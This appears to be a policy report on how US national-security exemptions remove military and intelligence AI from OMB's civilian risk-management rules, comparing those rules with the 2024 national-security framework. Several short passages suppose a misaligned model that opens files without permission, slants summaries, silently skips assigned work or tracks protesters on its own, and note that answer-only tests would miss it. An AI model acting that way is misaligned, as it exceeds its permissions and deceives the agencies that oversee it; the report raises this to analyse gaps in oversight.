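# National-security exemptions from civilian AI risk-management rules

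## What a national-security exemption is and how a system comes under one

A national-security exemption is a provision that excludes military or intelligence uses of AI from the safety rules a government applies to other uses. The United States and the European Union both have one. In the US, those rules are chiefly memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies' spending and computer systems. An exempt system can still fall under other rules, such as a Pentagon directive, a statute or a contract with the developer.

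Civilian AI rules try to stop an agency from relying on AI for a serious decision before anyone has checked how the tool performs in that job. OMB's March 2024 memorandum told agencies to test and monitor AI that affects people's rights or safety, and to stop using it if it did not comply. OMB's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), a reply to public comments on the draft, distinguishes these duties from ordinary computer-security approval. Security controls apply in much the same way to every system, whereas the AI duties depend on how an agency uses the output. It gives the example of a program that summarizes text, which needs different tests in different jobs.

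Defense and intelligence agencies are now large users of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In July 2025 the Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which has also called itself the Department of War since that September) brought in Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to build AI into national-security work (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). That December it opened GenAI.mil, a portal to commercial models. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary, said that roughly 80,000 people in the department used generative AI when the second Trump administration began, and that by September 2026 some 1.7 million of its 3 million personnel had used the portal, about half a million of them nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). A day later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million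 users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a higher count, which is hard to reconcile with the 1.7 million. Mazol also said that frontier models would go onto the secret and top secret networks.

Unlike a payroll database, these models pose a risk of misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims, or uses methods, that neither its developer nor its user intended.

### The statutory definition

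The US exemption depends on the term "national security system" (NSS). Section 3552 of title 44 of the U.S. Code defines an NSS as any information system that an agency uses or operates, or that a contractor runs on its behalf, if the system meets at least one of six conditions. Congress adopted the wording in 2002, and *Guideline for Identifying an Information System as a National Security System* (Barker, 2003) explained it for the agencies that had to apply it.

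- Intelligence: the system's function, operation or use involves intelligence activities. Barker took this to mean everything the intelligence agencies may do under Executive Order 12333, the 1981 order that sets out their powers.
- Cryptology: it involves cryptologic activities related to national security, which include intercepting foreign signals as well as protecting the government's own communications.
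- Command: it involves command and control of military forces. Barker included the equipment a commander employs in planning an operation, not only in directing one.
- Weapons: it involves equipment that is an integral part of a weapon or weapons system. Tools for attacking computer networks count as weapons.
- Mission: it is critical to the direct fulfillment of military or intelligence missions.
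- Classification: the procedures for classified information protect it at all times.

Congress made an exception for "routine administrative and business applications", including payroll, finance, logistics and personnel management. The exception narrows only the mission condition, so a payroll system that holds classified records is still an NSS. Logistics software can also fall outside the exception, because Barker did not count a system as routine if deployed forces depend on it directly. The exception is narrower in his guideline than in the statute, covering only systems that an agency uses exclusively for routine work. A shared platform that is essential to some mission would therefore be an NSS even if most of its users ask about travel claims.

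### One model, four uses

Suppose the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies use one frontier model in four ways. It answers soldiers' questions about their pay, summarizes intercepted messages for analysts, gives a headquarters staff proposed air-strike targets that an officer accepts or rejects, and controls an armed drone.

| Use | Conditions it meets | National security system? |
| --- | --- | --- |
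| Payroll questions | None, on an unclassified network | No |
| Summaries of intercepted messages | Intelligence and cryptology; almost always classification | Yes |
| Proposals for strike targets | Command; usually mission and classification | Yes |
| Control of an armed drone | Weapons and command | Yes |

The definition applies to the system around the model, so copies of the same model can sit inside an NSS and outside one. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reported that ChatGPT joined the Pentagon's approved tools in August 2026 for unclassified work only. A soldier's question about pay is unclassified work, but once the Pentagon has put the model on its secret network, the same question typed on that network runs on an NSS. A payroll system at an intelligence agency could arguably be an NSS even without classified data, because Barker read "intelligence activities"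 so widely.

Intercepted messages are the easiest of the four to classify, and this use of AI is near. According to *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026), the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign signals, wants AI to help its analysts search very large stores of data. The military calls strike proposals decision support, meaning that the model recommends and a person decides. That distinction matters a good deal under the rules on autonomous weapons, but it doesn't affect the exemption, since planning is already part of command and control.

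### Who decides whether a system qualifies

The head of each agency designates an information security official, who determines which of the agency's systems are NSS. Barker's guideline supplies a checklist with one question for each condition, and a yes to any question makes the system an NSS. Agencies may use another method, though the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a civilian regulator, puts the checklist at the start of its *Authorizing Official Program Guidance Documents*.

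A system's status can also change. If the manager of a military or intelligence mission concludes that the mission now depends on a system, the manager must tell the agency that owns it, and the system becomes an NSS. When the mission ends, a system that qualified only on that ground stops being an NSS. An owner who disagrees can take the matter to OMB and to the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), the interagency body that sets security policy for these systems. The guideline provides no way for anyone outside the executive branch to contest a designation.

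Some people who commented on OMB's draft in late 2023 argued that an agency could shield a law-enforcement or immigration tool by pointing to a trivial national-security purpose. They also asked what would happen to systems that serve both national-security and other purposes. OMB kept the exclusion for national security systems unchanged. Its officials answered that President Biden's executive order on AI required it, and that agencies do not designate such systems lightly because the status brings stringent cybersecurity controls. They were right about the order, but their second argument is weaker, since an agency that already runs a classified network has paid for those controls and adding another AI tool presumably costs it little.

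### Who writes the rules instead

The AI exemption builds on an older division of authority over computer security. Under section 3553 of title 44 of the U.S. Code, *Authority and functions of the Director and the Secretary*, OMB sets information-security policy for federal agencies and the Department of Homeland Security administers it. For NSS, OMB only oversees compliance with the statute and reports to Congress each year. The secretary of defense and the Director of National Intelligence (DNI) hold OMB's policy-making powers over their own systems wherever a breach would have a "debilitating impact" on the mission, whether or not the system is an NSS.

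The U.S. Code's *National security systems*, section 3557, makes the head of each agency responsible for protecting every NSS the agency runs. CNSS issues the detailed standards, including *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2022), which sets the minimum an agency must do when it chooses security controls. The director of the NSA serves as National Manager, the technical authority who approves cryptography, assesses how well agencies defend their systems and can order emergency measures.

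President Trump reorganized this layer in June 2026 with National Security Presidential Memorandum 12 (NSPM-12), published as the White House's *National Policy for the Cybersecurity of National Security Systems* (2026). It rescinds the 1990 directive behind the old arrangement and a memorandum known as NSM-8, the White House's *Improving the Cybersecurity of National Security, Department of Defense, and Intelligence Community* (2022). CNSS now has four members, representing the Pentagon, the DNI, OMB and the NSA, and is chaired by a member of the National Security Council staff. Every agency that owns or operates an NSS must obey the committee's directives. Under NSM-8, the NSA director could issue standing security orders, known as binding operational directives. NSPM-12 gives that kind of power to the committee and leaves the director the power to issue emergency directives. OMB now oversees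 how civilian agencies run their NSS, except for any part of an agency that belongs to the intelligence community.

NSPM-12's effect on designation is harder to judge. NSM-8 let the NSA director question an agency's decision on whether a system was an NSS and, if the two could not agree, ask the agency head to report the dispute to the secretary of defense and the DNI. NSPM-12 has no such procedure. It requires each agency to update an inventory of its NSS every year and requires CNSS to form a working group to sort NSS from other systems at civilian agencies. Whether that makes designation stricter depends on how the group sorts them.

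NSPM-12 also keeps NSM-8's wider definition of a national security system (NSS). That definition covers systems that meet the six conditions, plus Pentagon and intelligence systems whose breach would have a debilitating impact. OMB's 2024 AI memorandum used only the six conditions. A Pentagon payroll system whose breach would have a debilitating impact could therefore be an NSS for cybersecurity but not for AI risk management.

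None of these provisions concerns how an AI model behaves. In the statute, "information security" means protection against unauthorized access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification or destruction. A misaligned model that broke into files it had no permission to open would cause a security incident in that sense, but one that slanted its summary of files it was allowed to read probably would not. NSPM-12 mentions AI only where the president tells officials to coordinate a report on cloud computing with NSPM-11, a separate memorandum on AI from the same month.

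### Four ways to exempt

OMB's exclusion applies to whole systems, so any AI inside an NSS is out of scope. Congress had used the same method for federal purchases of information technology. The U.S. Code's *Applicability to national security systems* (2023) exempts such systems from most of a general statute on those purchases. Its definition of these systems includes five of the six conditions and omits classification.

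A law can instead exempt systems by agency. The Advancing American AI Act, a 2022 statute on government use of AI, places no requirements on the intelligence community and does not require the Pentagon to list its AI uses. These exemptions apply regardless of what a system does, so even an AI payroll assistant at the Central Intelligence Agency would be exempt.

The EU AI Act exempts uses of AI whose purpose is exclusively military, defence or national security, regardless of which body carries them out. The same model on the same computer can therefore be covered for one task and exempt for another.

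With a waiver, the rule does apply, but a named official decides in writing that an agency need not follow it in a particular case. OMB's 2024 memorandum gave this power to each agency's chief AI officer. After commenters objected that the officers had too much discretion, OMB required them to certify each year that their waivers were still valid and to publish a summary of each with its justification. Congress lets the head of an intelligence agency "exempt" an individual NSS from the cybersecurity requirements, but the National Manager and the DNI must report every case, with the reasons, to the congressional intelligence committees. This exemption is closer to a waiver than to the NSS exclusion, because an official must sign it and someone outside the agency is told about it.

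### The case for exemption and the main objection

Governments usually defend these exemptions on grounds of secrecy, speed, expertise and constitutional authority. Secrecy is the most intuitive reason. Civilian agencies must publish lists of their AI uses, and some commenters told OMB that even those lists could help attackers. A public account of which messages the NSA reads with AI would help them far more. But secrecy can justify only withholding test results, not skipping the tests. The reports on cybersecurity exemptions show that Congress can receive sensitive findings in classified form.

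Speed matters most in a war or an arms race. Graham reported that the Pentagon's top AI officer answered calls for a slowdown in AI development by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". A commander may well need a targeting tool before a civilian-style review could finish. Speed is a much weaker reason to exempt a payroll assistant, or to skip tests that a developer can run once before any agency receives the model.

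The point about expertise is fair for weapons, which the Pentagon has tested for decades and a budget office has not. It fits misalignment less well, because a model's tendency to pursue unintended aims can be present in all four uses, and developers and specialist testers have much of the knowledge of how to detect it. The NSA is acquiring some of its own through a key role in the government's voluntary program for testing models, described in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The Constitution makes the president commander in chief, which is a reason for Congress to be cautious, though Congress has its own constitutional power to make rules for the armed forces. The president's authority is less of a reason to exclude OMB, which works for the president.

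The main objection is that the uses with the highest stakes get the least outside scrutiny. Of the four uses above, the definition leaves only payroll questions under the civilian rules, and those are the least likely to cause deaths. Some commenters asked OMB to drop every carve-out for defense and intelligence for similar reasons. Outsiders also tend to learn about exempt uses late and with effort. The Intercept had to sue for records of the Pentagon's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which Biddle (2026) described in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. Defenders can reply that inspectors general and congressional committees see programs that the public cannot, but the value of that oversight depends on the rules those overseers have to enforce.

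## The OMB rules for civilian agencies and what they leave out

The current civilian AI rules in the United States are two memoranda OMB issued on April 3, 2025. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21; OMB, 2025) governs how agencies use AI, and M-25-22 governs how they buy it. Officials quoted by the White House (2025) presented the pair as a way to remove "unnecessary bureaucratic restrictions". OMB's list of its memoranda, which runs to late June 2026, shows no replacement for either. In August 2026, the government's personnel office was still advising agencies on how to apply M-25-21.

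### How the exclusion passed from text to text

The exclusion of national security systems is older than either memorandum. President Trump's Executive Order 13960, of December 2020, set principles for trustworthy AI in government and required agencies to list their AI uses, but it excluded AI in defense and national security systems. Congress wrote the listing requirement into law in the Advancing American AI Act of 2022, but exempted the Pentagon from that requirement and the intelligence community from the whole act.

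President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, directed OMB to write AI risk-management rules for agencies. Section 10.1(i) excluded any AI used "as a component of a national security system" and left such uses to a separate memorandum. OMB issued its rules in March 2024 as M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management*, which repeats the order's exclusion in almost the same words. M-24-10 also excused the intelligence community from the minimum practices, the steps an agency must complete before and during a risky use of AI, even for AI outside national security systems, though it encouraged intelligence agencies to follow them.

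Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 when he returned to office in January 2025. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* points out that the revocation did not address what agencies had already done under the order. OMB did not replace M-24-10 until April, when it issued M-25-21. The new memo repeats the sentence on national security systems word for word and keeps the exemption for intelligence agencies. It does cover independent regulators such as the NRC, which the 2020 order had left out.

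A footnote in M-25-21 says national security systems "are governed through other policy". It refers agencies to the Pentagon's responsible AI strategy and directive on autonomous weapons, and to the DNI's principles of AI ethics. It doesn't mention the national security framework that Biden signed in October 2024, as promised in his order.

### OMB's legal argument

OMB told commenters that the exclusion reflected a limit on its legal authority, because Biden's order required the exclusion. That was a sufficient answer in March 2024, since OMB cannot override an executive order, but Biden had chosen the limit and could have removed it with another order. OMB also cited the Advancing American AI Act, but the limits in that act are narrower than the exclusion and would not stop OMB from requiring tests of an AI tool in an Army command system.

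OMB read its statutes more generously elsewhere in the same reply. When one commenter doubted that OMB could order an agency to stop using AI that broke the rules, OMB answered that the Advancing American AI Act lets it address any other matter its director considers relevant to the proper use of AI and the protection of government data. It also relied on the AI in Government Act of 2020 and its long-standing power over how agencies manage information technology. If those provisions allow OMB to make an agency stop using AI, they could plausibly allow it to require a test of AI in an NSS.

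A better legal argument, which OMB didn't make, is that Congress has repeatedly kept national security systems outside OMB's authority, first in computer security and then in most of the general law on technology purchases. A court might read the newer AI statutes the same way. Still, the order OMB had relied on was gone by April 2025, and the exclusion remained with its wording unchanged. That makes the exclusion look like a policy choice, which a president could probably reverse for Pentagon systems outside the intelligence community.

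### How a use becomes high-impact

Most government AI has to meet none of the minimum practices. They apply only to high-impact AI, which M-25-21 defines by what an agency does with the output. The output must serve as "a principal basis" for a decision or action, and that decision must have a legal, material, binding or significant effect on at least one of the following:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
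- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programs
- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets, including sensitive or classified information

A human check doesn't settle the matter. M-25-21 allows a use to be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight".

OMB also lists fifteen kinds of AI use that it presumes are high-impact when the output is a principal basis for a decision. They include medical diagnosis, the identification of criminal suspects, immigration risk assessments and decisions on federal employees' pay. Two entries sound military: the movement of vehicles or craft that could seriously injure people, and "kinetic or non-kinetic measures for attack or active defense". An armed drone would fit both, but the presumption doesn't apply to it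 because its AI is part of a national security system (NSS), which the rules exclude.

An agency can rebut the presumption. M-24-10 allowed only the chief AI officer to do this, based on a documented risk assessment, and required the officer to report the decision and supporting evidence to OMB within 30 days. Under M-25-21, another agency official can make the decision by notifying the chief AI officer in writing. The agency must still publish a summary of each decision and the reasons for it.

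M-24-10 had two categories of AI, which M-25-21 merges into one. AI was "rights-impacting" if it was a principal basis for decisions affecting matters such as civil rights, privacy or equal access to services, and "safety-impacting" if it could affect matters such as human life, the environment or critical infrastructure. M-25-21 doesn't mention the environment. It also drops the extra duties that applied only to rights-impacting AI. Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, lists them: agencies had to look for unfair effects and reduce them, monitor for discrimination, notify the people affected and let them opt out.

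### The minimum practices

M-25-21 has seven minimum practices.

| Practice | What the agency must do for a high-impact use |
| --- | --- |
| Testing before deployment | Run tests that reflect the results it expects in real use, and plan how to reduce the risks |
| Impact assessment | Document the purpose, expected benefit, data quality, costs, effects on privacy and civil rights, and dates for reassessment |
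| Monitoring | Test and review the AI periodically, where feasible, for harm to performance, security or rights |
| Training | Train and assess the people who operate the AI, using material specific to that system |
| Human oversight | Provide oversight that suits the use and, when practicable, a fail-safe |
| Appeals | Give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate |
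| Feedback | Let users and the public comment on the use, where appropriate |

The impact assessment is the agency's main internal check. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the AI must review it and record any concerns, and a named person must then sign to accept the risk. M-24-10 had assigned the independent review to the chief AI officer or an advisory board. According to Langevin, it had also required a plain-language public notice, which M-25-21 replaces with a looser duty to take feedback.

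An agency that rents a frontier model usually cannot inspect its code or training data. In that case, M-25-21 requires the agency to test the model in other ways, such as sending it questions and studying the answers, or giving the vendor test questions and obtaining the results. This testing takes little enough effort that a defense agency could do the same on a classified network, at least where it has its own copy of the model.

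None of the seven practices mentions misalignment. M-25-21's list of ways AI can create risk includes inaccurate or unreliable output, discrimination, use for an unsuitable task and deliberate manipulation by an outsider, but not a model pursuing an unintended aim. Some of the practices might still detect such a model. An agency must design its monitoring to detect "unforeseen circumstances", and OMB counts it as a risk if an application "silently declines to take an action". A periodic review of a model's work could reveal that it had skipped some of the benefit claims it was supposed to process. But a test that checked only answers would pass a model that got them right by using files it had no permission to open.

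OMB has since added a rule specifically for language models. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) sets out principles on truthful and ideologically neutral output, and gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to require compliance with them in contracts for these models. Agencies must also give users a way to report violations. Users could report a false answer, but the procedure is poorly suited to reporting a model that takes an unauthorized action. The memorandum expires two years after it was issued unless OMB extends it.

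### The deadline, waivers and publication

Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to document that their high-impact uses met the minimum practices. They had to "safely discontinue" any use that did not comply. M-24-10 had set a deadline of December 1, 2024, and allowed OMB to grant one extension of up to a year for a particular use.

M-25-21 has no such extensions but exempts pilot programs. A pilot must be limited in scale and duration, and the chief AI officer must certify it. People who deal with the AI must be able to opt in or out when possible, and the agency must still apply the practices "where practicable". M-25-21 doesn't cap the number of users or months, so a large agency could run a fairly substantial program as a pilot.

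The chief AI officer can also waive one or more practices for a particular application. The officer must find in writing, based on a risk assessment of that system and its context, that compliance would either increase overall risk to safety or rights or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". This test is identical in M-24-10 and M-25-21, though the memoranda differ in tone and Langevin calls the M-25-21 standard more permissive. M-25-21 also keeps the yearly certification and the published summary of each waiver. The officer cannot delegate the decision, and OMB receives a report within 30 days but does not have to approve the waiver.

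Agencies must also publish an annual inventory of their AI uses. For the 2025 inventory, OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) let agencies certify twenty common uses, such as summarizing a long report or generating code, without listing each separately, unless the use was high-impact. For high-impact uses already in operation, agencies state on the form whether they have done the testing, the impact assessment, the independent review and most of the other steps.

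Agencies can withhold entries that the law protects from disclosure, but they can't do so to prevent embarrassment or hide inefficiency. An agency that has waived practices for withheld uses must still publish the number of those uses and how many requirements it waived for each. A similar count could work for classified systems, since it would show how often an agency departs from the rules without describing the systems.

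### What the Pentagon must still do

M-25-21 has no general exemption for the Department of Defense. Its minimum practices apply to the department's AI outside national security systems, except in parts that belong to the intelligence community, such as the NSA. The practices would normally cover an AI tool for diagnosing patients in a military hospital.

| Duty | Civilian agencies | Pentagon, outside an NSS | Intelligence agencies, outside an NSS |
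| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Follow the minimum practices | Yes | Yes | No, but OMB encourages it |
| Report waivers to OMB and publish them | Yes | Yes | No |
| Publish decisions that a presumed use is not high-impact | Yes | Yes | No |
| Publish an inventory of AI uses | Yes | No | No |
| Name the most important uses in a public AI strategy | Large agencies only | No | No |

The Pentagon's exemption from the inventory weakens the duties that remain, because outsiders can read any waivers the department issues but have no list of uses to compare them with. M-24-10 partly filled this gap. It required agencies to publish yearly totals for uses they did not have to list individually, "such as those in the Department of Defense", including how many affected rights or safety and whether they complied. M-25-21 dropped that requirement.

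The Pentagon accepted that the practices applied to it. In its *Statement on DoD’s Compliance with M-24-10 and Transparency of AI Use* (2024), the Department of Defense committed to "full compliance" for every use that might affect rights or safety. The department said it kept an internal inventory like those of other agencies, had issued no waivers and did not plan to issue any for the time being. It was also working with other agencies to bring medical devices into compliance. However, it expected to finish verifying its approach only by January 10, almost six weeks after OMB's deadline, and the statement gives no number of uses. Without that number, the lack of waivers is weak evidence of compliance, because an agency that has classified few of its uses as risky would need few waivers.

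### How well civilian agencies comply

OMB published the combined inventory for 2025 on April 14, 2026. It lists 3,611 uses, and agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of them, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted 445 high-impact uses, or about 12% of the total. The year before, agencies had put 351 uses, or 16.5%, in the two older categories.

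Brookings also found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses already deployed lacked some of the required information about how the agency managed the risk. Agencies may have done the work but left the fields blank, and they had begun posting their inventories in January, before the April deadline. But the fields cover fairly basic matters, such as whether anyone tested the tool, and an agency that had done the work could fill in most of them quickly.

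Some agencies avoided the practices by deciding that a use was not high-impact. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years and found 32 that lost their risk label and eight that gained one. Nine of the 32 were law-enforcement uses at the Department of Justice, and the 32 included machine learning that sorts threats reported to FBI field offices. In more than half of the cases, the agency's reason was that the output was not the principal basis for a decision. Another 175 uses, or 85% of those with a risk label in 2024, kept one.

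FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reported that agencies also decided that 110 uses OMB presumes to be high-impact were not. Several agencies changed their inventories around the April deadline, some adding detail and others removing the high-impact label. Valerie Wirtschafter, who analyzed the inventory for Brookings, told FedScoop that the "principal basis" test was "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who had worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, thought the test confused some officials and gave others a loophole. She suggested asking instead whether the AI is part of the decision-making process, which is much easier to determine.

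The phrase was also in M-24-10, so the Trump administration didn't create the loophole. But according to Brookings, agencies in 2024 had to report uses where the AI could "control or significantly influence" an outcome, which is closer to Friedler's question. A tool that ranks threats for an FBI agent influences what the agent investigates first, even if the agent makes every decision.

The compliance plans that agencies published in the autumn of 2025 vary a good deal. Langevin found that the General Services Administration, which runs much of the government's shared technology, had a dedicated AI safety team to examine possible high-impact uses. The Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency, which supervises people on probation and parole in Washington, was still developing its waiver procedure. FedScoop reported that the Export-Import Bank and two financial regulators told OMB they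 had no high-impact uses.

OMB has attached few consequences to noncompliance. Commenters in 2023 asked it to make budget approvals depend on compliance, but OMB declined to commit to this. It can still ask an agency for its records or press for changes when it reviews an inventory.

Exempt agencies therefore miss less in practice than the text of M-25-21 suggests. If the Pentagon's command systems came under these rules, many would probably end up with incomplete forms, and others would escape because an officer makes the final decision. But they would also gain an independent reviewer and a named person who accepts the risk. Brookings could find the 32 lost labels only because civilian agencies publish their inventories. Nobody outside the government can make that comparison for the Pentagon.

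### The payroll assistant

M-25-21 covers the assistant that answers soldiers' questions about pay, because the assistant runs on an unclassified network and is therefore outside any national security system (NSS). The list of presumed high-impact uses includes pay, under the terms and conditions of "Federal employment". That phrase may not include military service, but the general definition of high-impact use covers significant effects on employment and on access to government resources.

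Whether a use is high-impact depends on what the finance office does with the assistant's answers. If a soldier asks when the next housing allowance arrives and the assistant gives the date, no official has decided anything, and the use is almost certainly not high-impact. But if the assistant calculates that the soldier was overpaid by $2,000 and the office deducts that sum from the next paycheck, the output is the principal basis for a decision with a material effect, and all seven practices apply.

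The intermediate case, in which a clerk looks at the assistant's calculation before approving the deduction, is harder. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets personnel policy for the civil service, addressed a similar question about hiring in August 2026. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reported OPM's view that AI output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the data, evaluates the reasoning and then adopts the result. The practices would therefore usually not apply to several common uses in hiring, including the evaluation of applicants. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed the clearer guidance but objected that an AI recommendation about a candidate would strongly influence the decision without being subject to required testing.

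OPM's reasoning is sound if the review is independent. The agency would need to distinguish a clerk who recalculates the soldier's pay from the original records, and so makes a separate decision, from one who merely approves two hundred deductions an hour. Staff cuts make careful review less likely. In October 2026, an information-technology official at the Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). An agency could then avoid the minimum practices by relying on a human review that it no longer has the staff to carry out.

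If the Pentagon treats the deductions as high-impact, it has to test the assistant on pay records with known answers, assess its effects and have someone accept the risk in writing. It must keep checking the assistant after the vendor changes the model, and give soldiers a way to have a person review a deduction. The Pentagon's chief AI officer could waive some of these steps, but would have to publish the reasons.

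All these duties would end if the Pentagon moved the assistant to a secret network, even though the calculation and the soldier's paycheck would stay the same.

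## The 2024 National Security Memorandum and its separate rules

On October 24, 2024, President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), and the White House published a companion framework. Together they set separate safety rules for AI inside a national security system (NSS). Both were in force until June 5, 2026, when President Trump rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance" through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026).

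The White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024) is mainly a strategy. It gives agencies tasks on hiring, computing, counterintelligence and the testing of frontier models, and it orders a separate framework, which held the rules on use. *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, a guide from the Washington research institute CSIS, notes that the memorandum is mostly about frontier models, while the framework applied to all AI. The White House could also amend the framework more easily than the memorandum, through a committee of second-ranking national-security officials.

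The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* was meant to ensure that every federal use of AI came under either OMB's civilian rules or the framework itself. If the Pentagon had moved its payroll assistant to a secret network in 2025, the assistant would have moved from OMB's rules to the framework's instead of escaping both. But there was a gap for intelligence agencies' AI outside national security systems, because OMB had excused those agencies from its minimum practices and the framework covered only AI inside such systems. The framework also left out most research and the evaluation of products before purchase.

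### The prohibited uses

The framework barred agencies from using AI with the "intent or purpose" to do any of nine things:

- profile, target or track people solely because they exercise constitutional or other legal rights, such as free speech and assembly
- unlawfully suppress or burden free speech or the right to a lawyer
- unlawfully disadvantage someone because of ethnicity, national origin, race, sex, gender, gender identity, sexual orientation, disability or religion
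- detect or infer a person's emotional state, except for a lawful and justified reason such as the health of consenting government staff
- infer a person's religion, ethnicity, race, sexual orientation, disability, gender identity or political identity from biometric data alone
- estimate civilian casualties and other collateral damage before a strike, unless the agency has rigorously tested the system for that use throughout its life and trained staff oversee the estimates
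- make the final decision on a person's immigration status or admission to the United States
- circulate intelligence reports that rest solely on AI output without warning the reader
- remove the human "in the loop" from actions critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons

The bans on burdening speech and disadvantaging protected groups covered only unlawful conduct, so they added little to existing law. The ban on tracking people for exercising their rights was weak because it applied only to tracking done "solely" for that reason, and an agency that watches a protester can usually give another reason. In expert reactions published by Just Security, an online forum on national-security law, Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center and Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union both objected to that wording. Toomey wrote that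 the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security had long used other reasons to get around similar limits.

The nuclear ban was firmer, and Congress has also set policy on the subject. The ban required humans to keep a role in both informing the president and carrying out an order, so it arguably covered a model that summarizes missile warnings.

The bans depended on what the agency intended, so they did not cover misaligned behavior by a model. If a model had begun tracking protesters on its own while working on another task, the agency would not have broken the bans, although its monitoring duties might have required it to respond.

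### The high-impact list

AI was high-impact under the framework if its output was a principal basis for a decision or action that could create or worsen a serious risk to people's safety, privacy or rights, to national security, or to international norms and democratic values. The framework also presumed that a use was high-impact if the AI controlled or significantly influenced the outcome of any of these activities:

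- tracking or identifying people in real time from biometrics alone, for military or police action
- classifying someone as a terrorist, insider threat or other security threat, where this could affect their safety, liberty, job, immigration status or rights
- determining a person's immigration classification or admission
- any activity on OMB's 2024 civilian list, if it took place in the United States, affected US persons or bore on immigration
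- designing, testing or managing sensitive chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials that someone could unintentionally turn into a weapon
- running malicious software in which AI rewrites code without human oversight in a way that risks unintended operation, spreads by itself or damages critical infrastructure
- producing and circulating finished intelligence analysis by AI alone

"Significantly influenced" is a lower bar than "principal basis", the test that OMB's 2025 rules apply even to their own list of presumed uses. The framework was less strict about exceptions because it had no procedure for rebutting the presumption, whereas OMB's 2024 rules set conditions for doing so. Department heads could add categories to the prohibited and high-impact lists and had to publish any unclassified additions.

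A separate category protected soldiers, civil servants and people with a job offer when AI output was a "significant basis" for a decision that materially affected them. It would probably have applied if a clerk approved a pay deduction after glancing at an AI assistant's calculation, though the civilian rules might not cover the same deduction.

### The minimum practices beside OMB's

Agencies had 180 days, until April 22, 2025, to begin following the framework's minimum practices for high-impact AI. The White House had told the framework's drafters to stay as close as feasible to OMB's M-24-10, the civilian memorandum then in force. In the table comparing the two, the first twelve rows are the framework's own practices, and the last two are civilian duties that the framework dropped or narrowed.

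| Practice | National-security framework | OMB's 2024 rules | The framework was |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk and impact assessment | Purpose, benefits, risks, possible failures and data quality | The same, plus the people most affected | Slightly weaker |
| Testing before use | Test in a realistic setting and do not use AI that fails | The same | Equal |
| Independent evaluation | "To the extent practicable" | In every case | Weaker |
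| Discrimination and bias | Identify and reduce it in all high-impact uses | Only for rights-impacting AI, but stop if the agency cannot fix it | Broader but less strict |
| Overreliance on AI | Separate processes to reduce it | Part of operator training | Stronger |
| Operator training | Cover the tool's limits, risks and likely failures | Cover the specific tool and repeat periodically | Equal |
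| Human oversight | Make clear who is accountable and how to escalate a decision | Identify decisions AI may not take alone, and add a fail-safe | Weaker |
| Staff reports of unsafe or anomalous uses | Provide channels and protections | No such practice | Stronger |
| Monitoring | Test regularly and give operators the results | Monitor continually, including for attacks on the AI | Equal |
| Periodic review | At "appropriate intervals" | At least yearly, with new tests | Weaker |
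| New risks | Reduce them "as appropriate" | Reduce them, or stop using the AI | Weaker |
| Senior approval of the riskiest uses | Required, including where a use could harm US foreign policy | No such practice | Stronger |
| Public notice and consultation | None | Notice for all covered AI, consultation for rights-impacting AI | Weaker |
| Notice, appeal and opt-out for individuals | Notice and appeal for government personnel only | All three for people affected by rights-impacting AI | Weaker |

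The framework's weaker requirements matter most after an agency has deployed a system. OMB required agencies to retest systems every year and after any major change, which is useful when a vendor updates its model often. The framework let each agency choose the interval. Unlike OMB, it also did not explicitly order agencies to stop using a deployed system whose risks stayed unacceptable, though they were not supposed to deploy a system with unacceptable risks.

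Some loss of notice was unavoidable, since the NSA cannot tell a foreign target that a model flagged his messages. But the framework also covered watchlists and immigration decisions, and it gave the people affected by them no notice or appeal. Toomey accepted that the timing and form of notice may depend on the setting, but argued that agencies should not escape the duty to give notice by invoking national security.

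In April 2025, OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21 and dropped many of the civilian duties. For the next fourteen months, the national-security rules were stricter on paper than the civilian ones in several respects. They required agencies to look for bias in every high-impact use, guard against overreliance and give staff a channel for reporting anomalies. M-25-21 includes none of these as a separate practice. The civilian rules still had better provisions on independent review, appeals and public feedback.

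### Who could waive a practice

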